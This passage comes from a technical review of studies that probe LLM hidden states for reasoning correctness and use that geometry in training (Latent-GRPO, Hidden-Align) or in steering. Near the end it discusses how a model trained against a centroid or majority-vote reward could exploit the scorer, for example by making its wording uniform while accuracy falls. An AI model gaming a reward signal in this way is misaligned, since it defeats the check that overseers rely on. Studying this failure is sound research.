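| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Recoverable until one fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

The 81% is less bad than it sounds because 83% of the 8B model's traces are correct. A probe that gave every trace an 83% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated but miss every error. However, the cutoff doesn't explain why the probe misses traces with a fatal step so much more often than traces that stay recoverable. With controls for length, difficulty and two other variables, the difference was still 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model.

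One possible explanation is that the probe partly detects how settled the model's answer is. After a fatal step the model rarely recovers, so its answer may be as settled at the end as in a correct trace. A trace with a recoverable error may end before the model has settled on an answer. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that errors a model repeats consistently are harder to detect.

The ordering also depends on how the probe is trained. For the 8B model, the original probe scored a trace with a fatal step higher than one with a recoverable step 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the continuations as targets for incorrect traces, and it did so 40% of the time.

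### Labels that measured the token limit

Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how a test of what hidden states add can go wrong. On 680 answers to 170 GSM8K problems from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, six measures of length and confidence had an AUROC of 0.731, hidden states had 0.745, and both together had 0.797. The gain of 0.066 over the six measures alone had a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.112, which looks like solid evidence that hidden states add something.

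But many of the labels were wrong. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other GSM8K problems, the original limit of 224 tokens stopped many traces before they reached an answer, and only 60.6% of all answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the software could parse were correct, or about 92% of all 2,400 answers. The original procedure had marked 747 correct answers as wrong, about 79% of all the answers it marked wrong. A classifier trained on such labels learns mainly to predict which traces will run long.

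Where each trace was cut also depended on the label. To hide the answer from the probe, the procedure cut each trace at the answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. Only a trace that mentions the correct number can be cut at that number, so the cutoff point provides some information about correctness.

On a set of synthetic logic questions, the cut at the final-answer marker often came too late, because 871 of 1,557 parseable answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion. The probe may therefore have detected a stated answer instead of predicting one. This is not a flaw in itself in a study of finished traces, which all contain an answer, but it makes a strong text baseline essential.

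### Forecasting before an answer appears

Kirin then generated new logic questions and gave the probe only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each trace, leaving out traces that had already stated an answer. The results depended heavily on the baseline.

| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
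| Second set, confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

In the first two rows, "both" gives the same result as hidden states alone because Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of surface features, which left the surface features with almost no weight. The last row uses a corrected method that compresses only the hidden states.

The question features were the length of the prompt, the depth of the proof, three counts of its contents and which option was correct. Adding them to the baseline reduced the gain on the second set from 0.153 to 0.053, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also divided the questions for cross-validation in 31 ways, and the interval excluded zero in only 16 of them. There is therefore only weak evidence that the hidden states add information across questions.

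The second set had 73 held-out pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect trace for the same question, so difficulty was fixed within a pair. The probe ranked the correct trace higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the confidence baseline. Classifiers that used only the text did about as well as the probe. DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned on the same prompts and 48 tokens, ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, and a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences ranked 75% correctly.

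The within-question result has not carried over to other settings. The probe ranked the correct trace higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance, but are wide enough to allow a modest effect.

### Choosing among finished answers

Kirin also tested probes on complete answers, a setup closer to that of the clustering studies. On 39 questions where the four samples included both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features picked a correct answer 35 times. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one sample had no parseable answer, so avoiding those samples helped a great deal.

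Kirin then resampled until every question had four parseable answers. On 32 mixed groups, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe may be better, but the difference of three questions is too small to tell.

Agreement between samples is a harder baseline to beat. The early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust when the baseline included the agreement, length and confidence of the finished answers. But among logic answers that matched every other parseable answer to the same question, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69. This is weak evidence that hidden states contain information that agreement doesn't capture, because only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong and the comparison was between answers to different questions.

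### How much of the signal is confidence?

A probe may also be detecting the model's confidence in another form. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden state vector reduced the probes' correlation with loss by 60.3% on average across 14 models. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289.

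The 60% figure does not apply directly to reasoning traces, because loss on a token is defined by the model's probabilities and so necessarily overlaps with confidence. A model can be confident in every token of a solution and still misread the problem. The result is still a good reason to include confidence in any baseline.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) built a stronger baseline from the answer, its wording and format, the model's confidence, agreement between repeated samples and the question itself. The paper tested it on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall catalogue identifiers, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. The other was multiple choice.

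| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 24% |

Hidden states score much higher on recall than on multiple choice, but they add far less to the baseline on recall. Li and colleagues attribute this to the baseline already being nearly perfect on recall. The last column, which divides each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1, supports that explanation. Llama's multiple-choice gain stands out partly because the baseline omitted the explanations Llama wrote. When Li and colleagues included the full response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, which is 17% of the possible gain.

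The benefit of using hidden states also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes on hidden states from before the models had generated anything with baselines that used only the question. On factual questions from the PopQA dataset, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 25 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. The gain was only four points for Qwen3-1.7B and about six for Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference. However, the baselines used word counts and simple features, and a fine-tuned text model might have reduced the gain for Llama.

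Carmichael found almost no remaining signal about token loss in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A model's signal can therefore be weak for one kind of error and strong for another.

### A solution that can still succeed

Partway through a trace, "correct" can mean that the work so far is sound or that the final answer will be right. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) separates these meanings with ChainSearch, a puzzle in which a model combines numbers to reach a target and can backtrack. For example, the numbers might be 2, 3 and 10 and the target 32. Multiplying 3 by 10 leaves 30 and 2, which add up to 32, but adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 10, which cannot make 32. The final answer can still be right after this dead end if the model backtracks, or wrong after the good first step if the model makes a mistake later.

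Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on these puzzles. They labelled each step by whether the target was still reachable without backtracking, and separately by whether the final answer was correct. Probes for final-answer correctness performed above chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The directions for the two labels were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of around 0.5 in the attention heads where they were closest, so a probe that detects whether the target is still reachable does not necessarily detect whether the final answer will be correct.

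The AUROC of 0.94 does not measure how much hidden states add to the text, because ordinary software can check a finished expression perfectly from the text alone. Nwadike and colleagues also give an incorrect example of a dead end. They write that 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 cannot make 425 without backtracking, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be confined to this example, but the reachability results depend on labelling such positions correctly.

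### Why a probe and a centroid can disagree

A trained probe can find a signal that distance from a centroid misses, because it learns which directions to ignore. If correct and incorrect traces have centroids s and f, and both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for separating them is:

w = Σ⁻¹(s − f)

The direction w differs from the line between the centroids whenever the traces vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the centroids are 4 apart in one coordinate and 1 apart in another. Within each group, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because it reflects the method used, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then w relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and is 75 degrees away from the line between the centroids. Ranking traces along w gives an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.62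 along the line between the centroids.

Kazei found a similar difference in real hidden states. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best probe direction for separating refusals from wrong answers was 63 degrees from the line between their centroids. That line also reflected the topic of the question.

Distance from a pooled centroid loses even more information, because it doesn't show which side of the centroid a trace is on. Traces two units from the centroid get the same score whether they lie towards the correct group or the incorrect one.

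Subhnil and colleagues tried an untrained distance score on a related task, which was to find the fatal step within a trace. The score measured how far each step's hidden state lay from those of correct traces for the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for assuming that later steps were more likely to be fatal. Trained probes were not clearly better than a rule based on length at this task either, so the distance measure was not the only reason for the poor result.

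A probe can predict correctness well even when correct and incorrect traces don't form separate clusters. In the example with an AUROC of 0.93, the two groups are long bands lying almost on top of each other, and many correct traces are much closer to incorrect ones than to other correct ones.

A failed linear probe doesn't rule out a cluster either. Suppose all correct traces lie at (0, 0) and equal numbers of incorrect ones lie at (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Distance from the correct centroid separates the two groups perfectly, but every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it ranks as many incorrect traces above the correct ones as below them. Researchers should test both a probe and a distance score on the same traces.

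### A test that would isolate correctness

The most informative problems for such a test are those where one wrong answer is about as common as the right one. An example is the AIME problem on which 291 was nearly as common an answer as the correct 104. Agreement barely distinguishes the two groups there, and difficulty is the same for both. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Find 300 such problems by sampling many, and collect 64 traces for each with a generous token limit. Report how many traces still hit the limit.
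2. For each problem, keep equal numbers of correct traces and traces with the common wrong answer, matched as closely as possible for length. Give them all the same closing words.
3. Record hidden states at the anchor token and the final token in every layer. Choose the layer and all other settings on separate problems.
4. Build a baseline from surface features, confidence and each answer's share of the votes. Add a language model fine-tuned to judge the same text, and a probe on a different model that processes it.
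5. Score the traces by distance from the problem's pooled centroid, by distance to class centroids from other problems, and with a linear probe trained on other problems.
6. Calculate AUROC within each problem for the baseline, for each hidden-state score and for the two combined. Average over problems, and calculate intervals by resampling whole problems.

With 20 correct and 20 incorrect traces per problem, chance alone would give each problem's AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the true AUROC also varied between problems with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 300 problems would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.02. That would be precise enough to detect a gain of 0.05, for which Kirin's 73 pairs were too few.

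Because the two groups are equal in size, the pooled centroid would favour correct traces only if they were more tightly grouped than the wrong ones. If the pooled centroid performed at chance while the class centroids did well, correct traces would share a direction across problems without clustering more tightly than wrong ones. If the fine-tuned reader matched every hidden-state score, as it did within Kirin's second set of logic questions, the geometry might still detect errors with little compute, but it would add no information beyond a careful reading of the text.

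## Does training or steering by the geometry improve reasoning?

Error detection that takes little compute could be enough for training, which needs a score for every trace the model writes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) normally gives a trace a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then centres and scales the rewards within the group to get each trace's advantage. The update makes traces with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

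Zhang and colleagues replace the right-or-wrong reward with the score from their iterative centroid algorithm, which runs from 1 for the nearest trace to 0 for the furthest and needs no answer key. They call the method Latent-GRPO. (*Latent-GRPO* (2026) describes a different method with the same name, for models that reason in weighted mixtures of tokens instead of ordinary text.)

This reward behaves differently from one based on an answer key when all the traces agree. Suppose all eight traces for the pencil problem are correct, and seven lie 0.25 from the centroid while the eighth lies 0.26 from it. The eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6, the same as if it lay 1.03 away. Latent-GRPO therefore makes the model less likely to write a correct solution that is slightly unusual, whereas a reward based on an answer key would be the same for all eight traces and leave the model unchanged.

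### Results of Latent-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues compared Latent-GRPO with two other rewards, one based on GPT-4o's verdicts and the other on software rules that check the answer against the key. Open-Platypus is a mixed collection of reasoning questions, and software rules cannot mark the answers to many of them.

| Training data and reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
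| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 53.52% | 64.20% | 72.12% |
| GSM8K, rules | 58.41% | 71.55% | 79.87% |
| GSM8K, Latent-GRPO | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 52.94% | 65.77% | 77.44% |
| MATH, rules | 55.63% | 42.14% | 62.63% |
| MATH, Latent-GRPO | 58.47% | 78.51% | 77.53% |
| Open-Platypus, GPT-4o | 34.45% | 56.69% | 65.21% |
| Open-Platypus, Latent-GRPO | 40.56% | 64.82% | 78.06% |

On GSM8K, Latent-GRPO scores 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the rule-based reward, which is surprising because the rules use the right answers. Zhang and colleagues credit the graded reward, which carries more information than a 0 or a 1. Chance could explain a gap this small at any one model size, so the result is persuasive only because all three sizes agree. The accuracies also don't quite fit a single pass over the 1,000 validation problems, since 61.25% of 1,000 is 612.5. The comparison leaves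 out the models' GSM8K accuracy before training, so it ranks the rewards but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

Latent-GRPO trained models 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as GPT-4o judging did, but no faster than rule-based scoring. With the 0.6B model, one pass through the GSM8K training problems took 431 minutes with Latent-GRPO, 435 with rules and 768 with GPT-4o. The speed-up over GPT-4o depends on how slow the judge is. The limit of two requests a second accounts for only part of the delay. Eight traces for each of 2,000 problems make 16,000 requests, which take 133 minutes at that rate, but judging added 337 minutes at 0.6B and 754 at 4B. The reported delay of one to two minutes per request doesn't explain why the same number of requests took longer with the larger model.

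### Awkward figures on MATH

Rule-based training on MATH gave 55.63% accuracy at 0.6B but 42.14% at 1.7B. The larger model should do better, and on GSM8K it did, by 13 points. A failed training run or a checker that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form could explain the drop. Either way, Latent-GRPO's 36-point lead over rule-based training at 1.7B is poor evidence that its reward is better. Latent-GRPO's accuracy is also slightly lower at 4B than at 1.7B, and at 4B it leads GPT-4o judging by 0.09 points.

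The other awkward figures come from a test of whether training preserves general ability. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of datasets, then tested them on five benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Before training | GPT-4o reward | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.6% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
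| Qwen3-4B | 97.0% | 96.4% | 97.5% |

The 0.6B model's accuracy fell by about ten points with Latent-GRPO and by more with GPT-4o, so the geometric reward is probably not the specific cause. Its average over the five benchmarks also fell, from 39.5% to 37.2%. The larger models' averages rose by 2.5 and 3.4 points, although the 1.7B model's scores fell on all three mathematics benchmarks. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' statement that Latent-GRPO "consistently maintains or surpasses" the untrained models' performance.

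Differences in test settings may explain part of the fall. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 73.8% on the 2024 AIME in Zhang and colleagues' table, but 24.8% in the table by Wang and colleagues, who switched off its long reasoning mode. Zhang and colleagues' scores for untrained models therefore probably come from tests with the mode on. The trained 4B model scored 74.6%, so it must also have reasoned at length, but a tighter token limit in the test after training could still have lowered the 0.6B model's score.

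### Pulling correct traces together

Wang and colleagues use the geometry in a different way. Their method, Hidden-Align, gets its information about correctness from an answer key. It starts with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and adds a term that pulls the correct traces for each problem together at the anchor token:

total loss = DAPO loss + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between correct traces)

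Training lowers the total loss, so it makes correct traces more alike. The extra term applies only when at least two of a problem's ten traces are correct. Wang and colleagues say the term adds no overhead, but their procedure runs the model over the traces again to collect the hidden states.

Qwen3-4B averaged 37.53% on eight mathematics benchmarks before training, 51.97% after DAPO and 58.16% after Hidden-Align. Hidden-Align outscored DAPO by 3.8 points at 1.7B and 5.4 points at 14B. Wang and colleagues then replaced Hidden-Align's extra term with alternatives and tested each at 4B on four of the benchmarks.

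| Extra term | Average accuracy | Change from DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.74% | – |
| Pull correct traces together | 49.68% | +7.94 |
| Push all traces apart | 45.25% | +3.51 |
| Push incorrect traces apart | 44.42% | +2.68 |
| Pull all traces together | 42.61% | +0.87 |
| Push correct traces away from incorrect ones | 41.19% | −0.55 |

They conclude that only pulling correct traces together improves results consistently. But pushing all traces apart, correct or incorrect, also raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, and its average gain was almost half as large. If tighter clusters of correct traces fully explained the improvement, pushing all traces apart should have lowered accuracy. The term that most directly widens the gap between correct and incorrect traces didn't help.

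The large gain at 4B also depends on exact settings. Halving the term's weight reduced the gain from 7.9 points to 2.0, and multiplying the weight by five produced a loss of 1.3 points. Applying the term at four earlier layers gained only 1.5 to 2.5 points. A real effect could be this sensitive, but a lucky training run would produce the same pattern, because every comparison uses the same top score of 49.68%. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since there were also gains at 1.7B and 14B. Repeating the 4B run with different random seeds would show how much of the 7.9-point gain remains.

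### Steering a model while it writes

Sun and colleagues changed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during generation instead of training it. They took correct solutions to GSM8K training problems, compressed the hidden state just before each step label to 128 numbers, and calculated the average for each step. They then measured how far the model's hidden state was from the average at each step of a new solution. When the distance, or its running total, exceeded a threshold, they moved the hidden state towards the average.

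Steering raised accuracy from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems where the original solution had six steps, and from 67.69% to 75.38% where it had seven. It made almost no difference where the solution had five steps or fewer. Sun and colleagues don't state the sizes of the six- and seven-step groups, but the percentages fit 171 and 65 problems. Steering would then have gained 13 problems in the first group and 5 in the second, a total of 18 of the 1,319 test problems, or 1.4 percentage points.

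At least 97% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. At six steps, steering therefore fixed 13 to 16 of the 42 wrong answers and broke at most three right ones. The imbalance is too large to be chance, but the steering direction may not have caused the improvement. The model wrote its original solutions without random sampling, so any disturbance to a failing solution gives the model another try.

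Another experiment by Sun and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. When a probe predicted that a trace would fail, they inserted another "Step" label just before the model gave its answer. This fixed 26 (29%) of the 90 wrong answers that the probe had flagged, without steering the hidden state towards any target. Steering at six steps fixed 31% to 38% of the wrong answers, but the comparison is rough because the two groups of problems differ. A better control would push the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction at the same moments, but they report no such test.

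There is better evidence that the hidden states can indicate when to intervene. Inserting "Step" in every trace lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while inserting it only in the 12% of traces that the probe flagged raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" lowered accuracy by 30.5 points without the probe and by 0.7 points with it.

### Why higher accuracy is not proof

If training or steering by the clusters improves reasoning, they provide a useful signal, but they don't necessarily represent correctness, because rewarding agreement among a model's traces can also raise accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base for giving the majority answer among its own traces. Early in training, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a copy trained with an answer key.

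They then chose 32 training problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate benchmarks still rose. So higher benchmark accuracy after training doesn't show that a reward favors correct answers. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, which is how He and colleagues, citing previous work, explain early gains.

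Latent-GRPO's results could have the same cause, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a majority-vote reward. A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of one model on problems where the majority answer is wrong, rewarding one copy by centroid distance and the other by majority vote. If centroid distance indicates correctness, the right answer should become more common with the centroid reward, or at least disappear more slowly than with the majority-vote reward.

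### Training against the signal

A trace's distance from the centroid may predict correctness at first but stop doing so once the model is trained to reduce that distance. Suppose six of eight traces end with "27." and the other two with "27 pencils." The six are closer to the centroid partly because of their wording, so training makes that wording more common. Over thousands of problems, the endings could become uniform without any improvement in the arithmetic.

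Zhang and colleagues argue that recalculating the centroid for every group keeps the reward suited to the model as it changes. This accounts for shifts in the hidden states, but the centroid still follows the majority when the majority is wrong.

In He and colleagues' longer runs, the reward for matching the majority answer kept rising while accuracy fell, and even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. Training remained stable over 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer, but not with 512 or more. They tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence but did not test centroid distance.

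Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems can make matters worse. A parameter that affects only one of N problems gets 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter that shifts the answers to all of them, such as a preference for a particular number, collects the signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows learning on each one without slowing the growth of a shared bias. In a simplified model with two possible answers per problem, the bias takes over when the number of problems exceeds roughly:

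N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In this simplified setting, the bias never takes over if the model starts confident enough. Ding also trained a small transformer on its own majority answers. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

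A centroid reward could have the same weakness, because closing phrases and answer formats are common to many problems. Zhang and colleagues might not have detected it, because they used instruction-tuned models, which often start out confident, and GSM8K problems that those models often solve. They also report final accuracies without showing how accuracy changed during training.

Wang and colleagues measured how similar correct traces were to each other at the anchor token during training. With DAPO alone, the traces became more similar early on, then abruptly less similar between about 400 and 500 updates. With Hidden-Align, they stayed similar throughout. Benchmark accuracy peaked after 160 to 200 updates with both methods and then declined, so correct traces can stay tightly clustered while the model gets worse. The measurements cover only correct traces, so they don't show whether incorrect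 traces moved closer to them.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, expected such changes and designed their training to account for them. They trained a separate network of 46 million parameters to score a model's hidden states and attention patterns. The network ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same question 79% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 85% for Qwen3-4B-Base. They added its score to the reward from an answer key and periodically retrained the network on new traces.

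The average score rose within each phase of training, but accuracy improved much less clearly. Adding the score to GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.4 points for the 1.7B model and only 0.2 points for the 4B model. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose by about 3.4 points for both. The answer key limits how much a model can gain by raising the score without solving the problem, and Latent-GRPO has no such safeguard.

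A simpler scorer may be harder to exploit. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses simple probes on internal features to reward factual accuracy, and warns that highly flexible reward models fitted to limited data are prone to exploitation. A centroid has no trained parameters, but a model could still get closer to one by making its endings more uniform.

Zhang and colleagues do not report whether distance still separates correct from incorrect traces after Latent-GRPO training. A researcher could test this by saving the model at regular intervals during training, sampling traces for held-out problems and calculating the AUROC of distance within each problem. Running the same traces through a frozen copy of the original model would help explain any decline. If distance still separates the traces in the frozen copy but not in the trained model, training has changed how the model represents them.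 If it fails in both, the traces themselves have changed, perhaps because the model now writes incorrect solutions that resemble correct ones.
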